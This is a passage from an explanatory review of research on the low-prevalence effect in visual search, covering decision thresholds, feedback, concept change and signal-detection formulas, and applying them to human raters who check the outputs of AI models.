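A rise in c describes a change in people's answers, which could have several different causes. Someone who misses a knife in a suitcase may never have looked at it, or may have looked but not found it suspicious enough to report. They may also have failed to recognise it, pressed "no target" too quickly, or been thinking about something else. Each of these raises the miss rate, but they should have different effects on false alarms and on the time people take to answer "no target".

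| Cause | False alarms | Time to answer "no target" | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needing more evidence about each item | Clearly fewer | Little change | People look at the target and reject it, and reject more harmless lookalikes too |
| Ending the search sooner | Slightly fewer | Shorter | People never look at the target |
| Pressing the key too quickly | Little change | Shorter | People correct the answer if they can |
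| Failing to recognise the target | No fewer | Little change | People look at the target and miss it, but don't reject more lookalikes |
| Mind wandering | More | Longer | Misses occur when people say their minds were elsewhere |

### The two-threshold account

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence affects two separate thresholds. The identification threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling an item a target. The quitting threshold determines how long the person searches before answering "no target".

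On this account, someone searching a suitcase looks at one object and gathers evidence about it. If the evidence exceeds the identification threshold, they report a target and stop. Otherwise they move on to another object. If they reach the quitting threshold without finding a target, they answer "no target", even if they haven't looked at every object.

When targets become rare, the identification threshold rises and the quitting threshold falls. The higher identification threshold makes people reject more of the targets they look at, but it also prevents false alarms. Someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible would also need more evidence when targets were rare, so the higher threshold isn't necessarily a failing. The lower quitting threshold makes people answer "no target" faster and miss more targets because they never look at them.

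How quickly people answer "no target" seems to depend on how long they are willing to search, not on how often they give that answer. Wolfe and Van Wert tested the simpler explanation, that people get quick and careless with whichever answer they give most often, using a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target. People didn't give the now-frequent "target" answer any faster, but they made more false alarms, and their rare "no target" answers became much slower.

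In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "no target" changed with prevalence, but d′ and the time they took to report a target did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a change in one overall criterion could not explain these results.

Their account assumes that people who haven't found a target always answer "no target", so it leaves out guessing. In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), participants could click on the target or, if they hadn't perceived one, press a general "target present" button. They used the button more often when the search was difficult and when targets were common. Some false alarms at high prevalence are therefore probably guesses, which would become less frequent as targets became rarer even if people judged each item as before.

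### Answers that people would take back

Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses are errors of action, in which people notice the target but have already pressed the wrong key. They let some participants change an answer, but only during the next trial. Before corrections, this group missed 8% of the target tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 27% at 2%. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant.

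Fleck and Mitroff found further evidence in the response times of the people who couldn't correct themselves. They answered 231 milliseconds faster in the trials leading up to a missed rare tool than in those leading up to one they found. They also slowed down by 161 milliseconds after a miss, so they apparently realised they had made a mistake even though nobody had told them.

Even so, hasty keypresses don't explain everything in this experiment. The corrected miss rate still rises from 4% to 10%, and with only ten people in the group, that rise could easily be real. The value of c calculated from the corrected miss rates and the false-alarm rates also rises, from about 0.3 at 50% prevalence to 1.1 at 2%, because the false-alarm rate fell from 0.80% to 0.03%. Those rates represent only about eight and three false alarms, respectively.

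The explanation fits harder searches less well. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a more difficult baggage search. People still missed more targets at low prevalence, even when they could correct their answers. Wolfe's team had also penalised people for answering too fast, and miss rates stayed high, but Fleck and Mitroff objected that those people may have waited before starting to search.

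The two sets of results are compatible if the difficulty of the display matters. When a hammer appears among a few separate objects on a white background, people can easily notice it just after they answer and correct themselves. In a cluttered suitcase, they may never notice the weapon, so they would not know to correct their answer.

### Targets that people look at and still miss

Eye tracking can show whether someone who missed a target ever looked at it. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Peltier and Becker in which targets appeared on 10% of trials. People had never looked at the target in 76% of misses, and in the rest they had looked at it but failed to report it.

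The 76% figure suggests that incomplete searches cause most misses of rare targets, at least in that task. But it is a share of all misses at low prevalence, and people also fail to look at some targets when they are common. It therefore doesn't measure how much of the increase in misses came from searching less.

The other 24% need a different explanation. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues investigated such failures in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), using eye tracking in some experiments and rapid serial visual presentation in others. The latter method shows items in quick succession at a pace the experimenter sets, so observers can't end a trial early, but they still missed rare targets disproportionately. Eye-tracking studies by Hout's group and others also found that people who looked at a rare target took longer to recognise it than a common one and were more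 likely to reject it.

Rejecting a target after looking at it could still be a criterion shift. A drift-diffusion model makes the difference clearer. It treats a decision as evidence building up over time towards one of two boundaries. When targets are rare, people may start closer to the "harmless" boundary and so need more evidence to reach the "target" boundary. If so, they should dismiss harmless items quickly and take longer over real targets. According to Becker and colleagues, Peltier and Becker's participants did both.

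Alternatively, people may gather less evidence from each item. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) discuss "looked but failed to see" errors, in which people miss something that is clearly visible. Becker and colleagues describe their proposal as an adjustable timer that limits how long a person inspects each item. If rarity shortens the timer, people will more often move on before they have enough evidence to notice a target. That would be a loss of sensitivity rather than a stricter criterion. The longer looks at rare targets fit a change in starting point better, because a shorter timer should also reduce the time people spend on targets.

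### Moving displays

If people miss rare targets mainly because they end each search too soon, the effect should shrink when there are no separate searches to end. Becker and colleagues tested this online with 193 people. Some watched 24 letter-like shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw the target, which was a T or an L depending on the person. The rest searched still displays of the same shapes, each of which stayed up for six seconds whatever key they pressed. The target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods.

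Across moving and still displays, people found 48.4% of the more common targets and 43.5% of the rare ones. The researchers detected no difference in the size of this effect between the two kinds of display. In the still displays, people also answered "no target" sooner when targets were rare, after 3.94 seconds instead of 4.20.

In a second experiment, every participant looked for both letters, one of which appeared in 40% of the periods and the other in 10%. Half of the periods contained a target, so people had no reason to stop searching sooner than in any other search with targets half the time. They still missed the rare letter more often, finding it 36.8% of the times it appeared, compared with 41.4% for the more common letter.

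Becker and colleagues explain these results with an activation threshold, an idea from an older model of search by Chun and Wolfe. In that model, people first take in the whole scene roughly, and items that stand out or resemble the target receive a high activation. People then examine only the items whose activation exceeds a threshold. If rarity raises the threshold, people examine fewer items. In a still display, they answer "no target" faster because they run out of items to examine sooner. In a moving display, they let more of the drifting shapes pass without examining them.

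This explanation fits the data, but the experiments didn't measure activation or track eye movements. A stricter identification threshold could also produce misses in a moving display. Becker and colleagues doubt that such a threshold explains the whole effect, mainly because earlier eye-tracking work with still displays found that people never looked at many of the targets. They also acknowledge that people could have "quit" the moving task by looking away from the screen.

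The claim that the effect is equally large in moving and still displays is weaker than it sounds. The overall effect in the first experiment was only about 5 percentage points. Judging from the reported statistics, the difference between the moving and still effects has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points, so the effect could have been much smaller in one kind of display than in the other.

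Chan and Chan, in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, studied a similar task in which items stayed in place but gradually changed colour. People again missed more targets when targets were rarer, but the target rate did not affect false alarms. Chan and Chan suggest that people guess less in continuous search because they don't have to answer on every trial. If so, false alarms fall in ordinary search experiments partly because people guess less when targets are rare.

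### Mind wandering

A long run of displays with no target is boring, and bored people may stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had people search for a T of a particular colour among 15 or 16 other coloured letters. The analysis included 60 people. A target appeared on 50% of trials for 33 of them and on 10% for the other 27. Each person did 1,420 trials, and on a quarter of them was then asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

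People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models with and without an effect of prevalence. For trials with a target, the model that best predicted accuracy included mind wandering but not prevalence. The paper's title is based on this result, but their conclusion is more cautious. They think prevalence affects accuracy partly through mind wandering and partly in other ways.

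Even the cautious conclusion may overstate the role of mind wandering. The models included a separate baseline accuracy for each participant, and each participant saw only one level of prevalence, so those baselines could account for much of the difference between the two groups. A model without prevalence could then predict answers almost as well as one with it, even if prevalence had a large direct effect. In the model that included both mind wandering and prevalence, prevalence did have a clear effect of its own.

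It is also unclear whether rarity made people's minds wander. When the display contained a target, the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering. When it contained no target, the difference between the groups was small and could have been zero. People can't know before a display appears whether it will contain a target, so boredom should have caused mind wandering equally on both kinds of trial. The sudden appearance of a rare target may have influenced what people said about their attention.

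The other measures also count against mind wandering as the main cause. People whose minds had wandered made more false alarms and took longer to answer "no target", whereas low prevalence usually produces fewer false alarms and faster "no target" answers, so mind wandering can't explain the usual pattern by itself. It may well add to the misses, though, and Dewis and colleagues point out that asking about it so often may have kept people more attentive than usual.

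### What counts as a criterion shift

Strictly, the criterion shifts when people need more evidence before deciding that an item they have examined is a target. But researchers calculate the criterion measure, c, from answers to whole displays, and it can rise even when people need no more evidence about each item than before.

Suppose a display has 20 objects and a person looks at n of them in random order. They recognise a target they look at with probability h, and mistake each harmless object for a target with probability f. Ignoring the small chance that they report the wrong object when a target is present, the rates are:

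hit rate = (n/20) × h

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways the miss rate could rise from 10% to 32.5%. At first the person looks at everything, with h at 90% and f at 0.5%. In the last two rows, they can tell individual objects apart as well as before but need more evidence, so f falls to 0.03% in the first of these rows and 0.07% in the second.

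| | Objects examined | h | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 90% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Stops sooner | 15 | 90% | 32.5% | 7.2% | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Needs more evidence | 20 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.7% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Does some of both | 18 | 75% | 32.5% | 1.3% | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Stopping sooner raises c by 0.5 and lowers d′, even though the person judges each object by the same standard and just as accurately. When the person also needs more evidence to call an object a target, the changes in d′ roughly cancel out, and the result looks like a pure criterion shift. The nearly constant d′ in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues therefore doesn't show that people search as thoroughly when targets are rare.

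Real data can look much the same. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker found that hit rates fell from 58% at 50% prevalence to 40% at 10%, while false alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. Calculated from those averages, d′ barely changes, from 2.3 to 2.4, while c rises from 0.9 to 1.5. This looks like a criterion shift, but in the same researchers' eye-tracking study, people had never looked at most of the targets they missed. Stopping the search sooner could explain such misses but not the drop in false alarms, so people were probably also guessing less or needing more evidence.

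The starting-point change in the drift-diffusion model is a criterion shift in the strict sense. A decline in guessing also makes people less ready to answer "target", but it doesn't change how they judge the items they examine. Stopping sooner and pressing the wrong key reduce hits without changing how much evidence people need to answer "target", so they only look like criterion shifts. A higher activation threshold is an intermediate case, because it makes people more selective about what they examine but not about what they report. Recognition failures and mind wandering should mainly lower d′.

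How much each cause contributes to misses probably depends on the task. Hasty keypresses were common with Fleck and Mitroff's simple displays, and incomplete searches were common when observers searched among letters. The identification threshold probably matters more where harmless items closely resemble targets, as in X-rays of luggage.

### The same causes in someone reading a text answer

None of these experiments asked people to check long text answers, so we can only infer how their results apply to raters. There is some reason to expect similar failures, since Wolfe and colleagues think the same mechanism makes people overlook typos and miss search targets. But people read text roughly in order, whereas they can look at the objects in a picture in any order.

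A rater with a lower quitting threshold would check the first few claims in an answer, find nothing wrong and approve it. They would spend less time on each review and miss more errors near the end of answers than near the beginning. They might also stop early deliberately if careful checking rarely turned up errors.

A higher activation threshold would be harder to notice. The rater would read to the end but check only the claims that seemed odd, so a wrong date in a fluent, plausible sentence could go unchecked wherever it appeared.

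With a higher identification threshold, the rater would notice that the date didn't quite match what they remembered but approve the answer anyway. They could probably point to the doubtful sentence if asked afterwards, and they should also flag fewer correct answers. A rater who failed to recognise the error would have read the same sentence without any doubt.

Hasty approvals are probably less common among raters who spend several minutes on an answer than among people who press a key every few seconds. An undo button would show how often they happen, because raters would use it to retract approvals they had just given. A rater whose mind wandered might read a whole paragraph without taking it in, and would probably take longer over the answer.

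Counts of approvals and flags can't separate these causes. Review times and the positions of missed errors would help, as would asking raters to mark which claims they checked and which they doubted.

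## Feedback, and the case in which rarity has the opposite effect

In some tasks, people become more willing to report a target as targets get rarer. If raters behaved this way, a better model would lead them to flag more good outputs and approve a smaller share of the wrong ones. Whether people become more or less willing seems to depend largely on how they learn that targets have become rare, especially on whether anyone tells them when they are wrong.

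### Blue dots and unethical proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. This share then fell in steps to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other. The students received no feedback on whether their answers were right.

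When blue dots became rare, people started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The change mostly affected colours in the middle of the range, and it did not occur in the group for which half the dots remained blue. Levari and his co-authors named this prevalence-induced concept change. As clear examples of a concept become rarer, people stretch the concept to include borderline ones.

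The effect still appeared when blue dots became rare suddenly instead of gradually, and when the researchers had told people that blue dots would become less common. Asking people to judge each colour consistently didn't stop it, and neither did offering $10 to the five most consistent participants, although the money seems to have weakened it. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue.

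Two further experiments used more complex judgments. In one, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and they judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats once threatening faces were rare. In the other, people acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies. After unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. This task is closer to a rater's job than any of the search tasks, because people read a text and accepted or rejected it.

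However, these experiments don't show that people catch more real targets when targets are rare. There is no correct answer to whether a purplish-blue dot is blue, so Levari and colleagues could not calculate a miss rate, d′ or c. Concept change should therefore affect raters most when the standard is vague. For example, a rater might pass a slightly misleading answer in a batch full of serious errors but flag it in a batch of good answers. Whether a date is wrong, however, doesn't depend on the other answers in the batch.

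### The same dots with feedback

The dot task differs from most search experiments in several ways. One is that it has no trial-level feedback, so observers aren't told after each item whether their answer was right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested whether this difference could explain the opposite results in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They analysed answers from 51 people who did the dot task online, once with feedback and once without. To give feedback, they had to define a correct answer, so they split the colour range in the middle. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% in both versions.

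When blue dots were rare, people who got feedback called fewer dots blue, whatever the exact colour, while people who got none called more dots blue. Since d′ hardly changed in either version, feedback determined whether c rose or fell. Researchers call a fall in c a liberal shift, and it means a rater flags outputs more readily.

A second experiment used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and people again became more conservative with feedback. People who started with the version without feedback showed concept change in it. Those who started with the version with feedback carried the strict criterion they had learned into the version without feedback, and kept it when targets became rare again.

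Lyu and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to their mistakes when they get feedback, and to how often they give each answer when they don't. Suppose someone detects 80% of targets and wrongly reports 20% of non-targets as targets. The table shows the results for 100 items at each prevalence if this person judges items the same way at both.

| Targets in 100 items | Misses | False alarms | "Target" answers |
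|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 | 26 |

A person who gets feedback learns that nine in ten of their mistakes are now false alarms, and demands more evidence before saying "target". Without feedback, they notice only that they say "target" about half as often as before. They may conclude that they have become too strict and start to accept weaker evidence.

This is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure what people were paying attention to. It also doesn't easily explain why people still called more of the borderline dots blue after Levari's team warned them that blue dots would become less common. The warning gave them a good explanation for saying "blue" less often. Perhaps people compare each item with the ones they have recently seen, so that an in-between dot looks bluer after a long run of purple ones. Levari and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind.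 In that case, a warning wouldn't change how the dots look, but feedback would give people a fixed standard to judge them by.

Concept change might also explain the puzzling result from David Gur's group, whose readers gave chest images higher confidence ratings as disease became rarer. We would expect this if the readers didn't know how many cases were abnormal and nobody corrected their answers.

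### Feedback in search experiments

Feedback appears to make the low-prevalence effect larger in search, but people usually still show the effect without it. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, experiments with trial-level feedback had larger criterion shifts than those without it (b = −0.97, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08, p = .034). The difference is nearly one standard deviation, which is large compared with the average shift of −1.80. The average shift without feedback would therefore be between −0.8 and −1.8, depending on how many of the pooled experiments provided feedback.

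Feedback may not explain the whole difference. The confidence interval almost reaches zero, and experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in ways that also affect the criterion. Caruso and colleagues point out that, if the difference is real, laboratory experiments with constant feedback exaggerate the effect to expect in jobs where people rarely hear about their mistakes.

Some experiments tell people their overall accuracy after a block of trials instead of whether each answer was right. The meta-analysis found no reliable effect of block-level feedback (b = 0.14, p = .454), but all six relevant estimates came from a single publication, so the question remains open.

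A direct comparison gave a more mixed result. Cox (2026) reported two experiments in a conference poster, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. People searched for a T among Ls, with a T present in 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare and answered "no target" sooner. The 98 people without feedback showed neither effect, but made more false alarms when targets were rare. Cox interprets the false alarms as concept change, but a lower criterion for reporting a target should also have reduced misses. These people may therefore have become slightly worse at telling displays with a target from displays without one.

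### Roads, cells, skin and faces

Researchers have also removed feedback from tasks that resemble real work. In most of these tasks, the conservative shift shrank or disappeared, but a clear reversal was uncommon.

In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers third-of-a-second dashboard-camera clips and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed an immediate response, such as a pedestrian or a braking car. Hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. The drivers were in three groups of 16, and each group received different feedback.

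| Feedback | Miss rate at 50% | Miss rate at 4% | c at 50% | c at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None after individual clips | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Without feedback on individual clips, neither the miss rate nor c changed significantly. These drivers still saw their overall accuracy every 60 clips, so occasional summaries apparently weren't enough to produce the full effect. When drivers heard only about the hazards they had missed, c rose by 0.40 instead of 0.75.

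With only 16 drivers in each group, a small effect could easily go undetected. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the same answers using danger ratings that 48 other drivers had given each clip on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated how dangerous a clip had to be for drivers to report a hazard half the time. When hazards became rare, this threshold rose by a statistically significant amount both with full feedback (0.30) and with none (0.13). The low-prevalence effect was therefore smaller without feedback but still present, although Caruso and colleagues describe the reanalysis as finding it only with feedback. Song and Wolfe found no sign of concept change, and suggest that road scenes may vary too much to produce it.

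In the blast-cell task, people adjusted their criterion only with feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports how the criterion, c, changed when prevalence fell from 50% to 20%. Among participants who began without feedback, c went from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices, a slight liberal shift that could be due to chance, and from 0.37 to 0.31 for experts. With feedback, both groups became more conservative, but experts shifted less than novices.

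Jeremy Wolfe, who led the 2005 luggage experiment, studied images of skin lesions in *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022). According to Caruso and colleagues, people showed the low-prevalence effect with feedback and a weak form of concept change without it. Wolfe also found that people were more conservative in the block of trials after one with feedback and few diseased images, and more liberal after one with feedback and many. Blocks without feedback had no reliable influence on the next block.

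The evidence on face matching is less consistent. People in these experiments decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the rare targets are mismatched pairs. In 2018, Papesh and colleagues found a low-prevalence effect only when they gave people feedback. Without feedback, they apparently found a small shift in the opposite direction. Two other teams tested face matching without feedback. One found a liberal shift, and the other found no significant change. In a related task, fingerprint examiners missed more of the rare targets when they received feedback, but showed no effect without it.

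Concept change has been most reliable for judgments such as colour, where people have no clear standard. When the standard is clearer, people seem less able to stretch it, so removing feedback mostly leaves their criterion unchanged.

### Why clinicians show the effect without feedback

This account doesn't easily explain why radiologists missed more of the inserted cancers in the clinic, where feedback is rare and slow. They probably learned from years of screening, rather than from feedback, that cancers are rare. The blast-cell experts may have brought a similar expectation. Those who began without feedback had a c of 0.37 when half of the cells were abnormal, compared with 0.04 for the novices. This is weak evidence, because only nine experts began without feedback and the researchers didn't know how common blast cells were in their usual work.

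Expectations also seem to last when people get no feedback. Some participants first did the blast-cell task with feedback, ending with a block in which only 20% of cells were abnormal. When prevalence returned to 50% and the feedback stopped, both novices and experts stayed conservative, with no sign of readjusting over the next 120 trials. A radiologist who gets little feedback might stay conservative for the same reason.

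Long experience explains the cytologists' results less easily. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, they received no feedback either, and their experience should have made them equally conservative whether abnormal photographs were common or rare. But people who are sure of most of their answers can estimate prevalence for themselves, and a cytologist can probably tell a batch that is half abnormal from one that is almost all normal. A drop from 50% to 20% among ambiguous cells is much harder to notice.

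This could also explain why people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment missed rare tools more often than common ones even without feedback, since the tools were easy to recognise and people knew roughly how often to expect them.

### Telling people that targets are rare

Telling people the prevalence can have much the same effect as feedback. In an earlier experiment with blood-cell images, Trueblood and colleagues stated the prevalence before each block but gave no feedback on individual answers. Both novices and experts became more conservative when the stated prevalence was low. In the drift-diffusion model, novices mainly moved their starting point towards the more common answer, while experts mainly changed how they evaluated each image.

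Vaguer information has had weaker effects. Kosovicheva and colleagues told drivers in the 4% session that hazards would be "relatively rare", but the drivers' criterion barely moved without feedback on each clip. Levari's team told people that blue dots would become less common, and they still showed concept change. A specific number may be more effective because people can compare it with how often they report a target, but none of these experiments directly compared numbers with vague warnings.

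In another of the road experiments, warning drivers about the low-prevalence effect made no significant difference. All the drivers got feedback, and half had also read that people often miss rare events and that they should look out for them. The drivers missed 37% of hazards when hazards appeared in 10% of clips and 57% when they appeared in 1%. Each driver saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence, so a modest benefit from the warning could have gone undetected.

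### Predictions for raters

These results suggest that how readily raters flag errors depends on what they know about their own accuracy and the model's error rate. Raters could still miss more errors for other reasons, such as reading less carefully.

Raters who get feedback on every output should show the largest rise in miss rate as errors become rare. Such feedback is only possible when someone already knows the right answers, as in a training batch. But a rater who learns in training that errors are rare may remain reluctant to flag outputs afterwards, even if the real queue contains many more errors.

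When raters get feedback on only some outputs, which outputs are chosen probably matters more than how many. If someone audits approved outputs and tells raters about the errors they missed, the miss rate should rise less, as it did for the drivers who heard only about missed hazards. If someone rechecks only flagged outputs, raters will hear about their false alarms but not their misses. This should make them at least as reluctant to flag outputs as full feedback would, although none of these experiments tested it. Feedback on seeded errors differs because seeding also makes errors more common.

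Raters told that 2% of a batch is wrong should flag fewer outputs, and miss more errors, than raters told that 20% of the same batch is wrong. Telling raters only that the new model is more accurate would probably have less effect.

Raters who get no feedback and aren't told the error rate are the hardest to predict. As errors become rarer, new raters should stay about as ready to flag clear factual errors, but they may flag more outputs when the standard is vague, such as whether an answer is misleading or unhelpful. Raters who have spent months finding very few errors are more likely to behave like the radiologists and approve doubtful outputs because they expect them to be fine.

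## The miss rate and the number of wrong outputs approved

A rater who becomes more reluctant to flag errors as they get rarer will approve a larger share of the wrong outputs. The number of wrong outputs approved may not rise, however, because the rater also sees fewer of them. The claim that raters "approve more wrong outputs" when a model improves can mean three things, and one can be true while another is false.

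### Three ways to count wrong approvals

Let p be the prevalence of wrong outputs, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The claim may mean that the miss rate rises:

m = wrong outputs approved ÷ all wrong outputs

It may also mean that more wrong outputs get through in every 1,000 that the rater judges:

wrong approvals per 1,000 = 1,000 × p × m

Or it may mean that a larger share of the approved outputs is wrong:

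share of approved outputs that are wrong = pm ÷ [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The expression in square brackets is the share of all outputs that the rater approves, rightly or wrongly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a rater approves 30 of them and flags 45 of the 900 good ones. The miss rate is 30%, the rater approves 30 wrong outputs per 1,000 reviewed, and 3.4% of the approved outputs are wrong.

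Search researchers usually report the miss rate, which is the proportion of targets that the observer misses. Someone who wants to know how many errors get through a fixed amount of checking needs the number of wrong outputs approved per 1,000 checked. The share of approved outputs that are wrong matters most to a developer who trains a model on the approved outputs, because it measures the quality of the training data.

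### The cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes

The effect of prevalence on the miss rate and the number of wrong outputs approved depends on how far the rater's cut-off moves. A useful starting point is a rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally.

In the bell-curve model, impressions of wrongness centre on 0 for correct outputs and on d′ for wrong ones, and the rater flags everything above a cut-off k. If Φ(x) is the proportion of the standard bell curve below x, the miss rate is Φ(k − d′) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(k). The share of outputs that the rater misjudges is therefore:

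p × Φ(k − d′) + (1 − p) × [1 − Φ(k)]

Raising k slightly adds misses and removes false alarms. If φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, misses increase at a rate of p × φ(k − d′) and false alarms decrease at a rate of (1 − p) × φ(k). The rater should keep raising the cut-off until the two rates are equal, which happens when:

φ(k − d′) ÷ φ(k) = (1 − p) ÷ p

Because φ(x) is proportional to e^(−x²/2), the left side simplifies to e^(d′k − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the best cut-off:

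k = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) give the same rule in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, but without the d′/2, because they measure the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. They also show that the rule matches Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer reports a target whenever the evidence and the prevalence together make one more likely than not. At 50% prevalence, a rater should flag an output if a wrong output is more likely than a correct one to give the impression it gives. At 2%, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a wrong output must be more than 49 times as likely as a correct one to give that impression.

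The formula divides the effect of prevalence by d′, so a rater who is worse at spotting errors should move the cut-off further. With a d′ of 1 and a prevalence of 2%, the best cut-off is about 4.4, and a rater who uses it misses more than 99.9% of wrong outputs. This makes sense because someone who approves everything at 2% prevalence is right 98% of the time.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

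If the two mistakes have different costs, the best cut-off also depends on their ratio:

k = d′/2 + [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]/d′

For a rater with a d′ of 2 at 2% prevalence, the best cut-off is 2.9 if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and the rater then misses 83% of wrong outputs. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best cut-off falls to 1.8 and the miss rate to 42%. If it is 49 times as bad, the two logarithms cancel out, and the best cut-off is the same as at 50% prevalence when misses and false alarms are equally bad.

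A higher miss rate at low prevalence can therefore be rational, even for a rater who judges each output as attentively as before. But Maniscalco and colleagues stress that it is rational only for a particular goal. A rater who tries to be right as often as possible may make choices that are sensible for that goal but bad for a developer who considers missed errors much worse than false alarms.

There is some evidence that people respond to both prevalence and costs in roughly this way. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared and how much people gained or lost by detecting or missing it. People detected fewer targets when targets were rare, but larger rewards for detection offset this. A model of someone maximising expected reward accurately predicted detection in every condition, but only after the researchers allowed for people's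 non-linear perception of the rewards. Earlier studies made no such allowance and found that people fell short of the optimum, so the result depends partly on how the researchers modelled the rewards' value to people.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets more quickly and accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger influence.

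People's cut-offs may also move less than they should according to the formula. In the road-hazard experiment by Kosovicheva and her colleagues, drivers who got feedback after every clip raised c from 0.24 to 0.99, a rise of 0.75, when prevalence fell from 50% to 4%. Their d′ was about 2.4, so if misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best c would have risen from 0 to about 1.3.

The mammography study gives an even larger gap. The radiologists' cut-off in the clinic would have been best if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas their laboratory cut-off implies a ratio below 2. If the true ratio was the same in both places, the radiologists moved their cut-off far less than the change in prevalence justified. The ratio almost certainly differed, though, because only the clinic had real patients, and estimates from 50 cancers and 50 normal cases are imprecise.

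### A worked example

The table applies the equal-cost formula to a rater with a d′ of 2. Keeping d′ fixed is a simplification, but the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change in sensitivity across search experiments.

| Prevalence | Best cut-off (k) | Miss rate | Wrong approvals per 1,000 | Correct outputs flagged per 1,000 | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
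| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 79 | 79 | 16% |
| 35% | 1.31 | 24% | 86 | 62 | 13% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 54 | 16 | 6% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 83% | 17 | 2 | 2% |

The miss rate rises at every step, but the number of wrong outputs approved rises only slightly before it falls. That number peaks when about 35% of outputs are wrong, and below about 23% it is lower than at 50%. The share of approved outputs that are wrong falls throughout, even as prevalence drops from 50% to 35%, because the rater approves 7 more wrong outputs per 1,000 but also 167 more correct ones.

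A rater who kept the cut-off from 50% prevalence when prevalence fell to 2% would still miss only 16% of wrong outputs, or about 3 per 1,000 outputs. But the rater would also flag 155 correct outputs per 1,000, and about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The best cut-off for 2% prevalence reduces total mistakes from 159 to 18 per 1,000, although nearly all of the 18 are misses.

Real raters may fall between these two cases. At 2% prevalence, a rater whose cut-off moved half as far as the formula recommends would miss 49% of wrong outputs. In every 1,000 outputs, this rater would approve 10 wrong ones and flag 24 correct ones. The number of wrong outputs approved would fall from the start as prevalence fell.

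The initial rise is larger for a rater who struggles to recognise errors. For a rater with a d′ of 1 who uses the best cut-off, wrong approvals rise from 154 per 1,000 outputs at 50% prevalence to about 192 at 33%. They do not fall below 154 again until prevalence is about 18%. This could matter for raters who judge difficult answers from a model that is still wrong a third of the time.

The rise also depends on the assumption that evidence from wrong and correct outputs has the same spread. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite evidence against this assumption for visual inspection. Studies that varied prevalence support using a measure called d_a with a slope of 0.6, which implies that evidence from targets is about 1.7 times as spread out as evidence from harmless items. If the example used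 that spread and a d_a of 2, the miss rate would go from 20% at 50% prevalence to 55% at 2%, and wrong approvals would fall steadily from 98 per 1,000 to 11. The small rise in the table is therefore not a reliable prediction about actual raters, though the large fall at low prevalence is much more secure.

### When the number can rise

No assumption about bell curves or cut-offs is necessary to find out whether the number of wrong approvals rises. Suppose prevalence falls from p₁ to p₂ while the miss rate rises from m₁ to m₂. The number per 1,000 rises only if p₂m₂ is greater than p₁m₁, or equivalently:

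m₂/m₁ > p₁/p₂

The number of wrong outputs approved rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than prevalence falls. If errors become half as common, the miss rate has to more than double.

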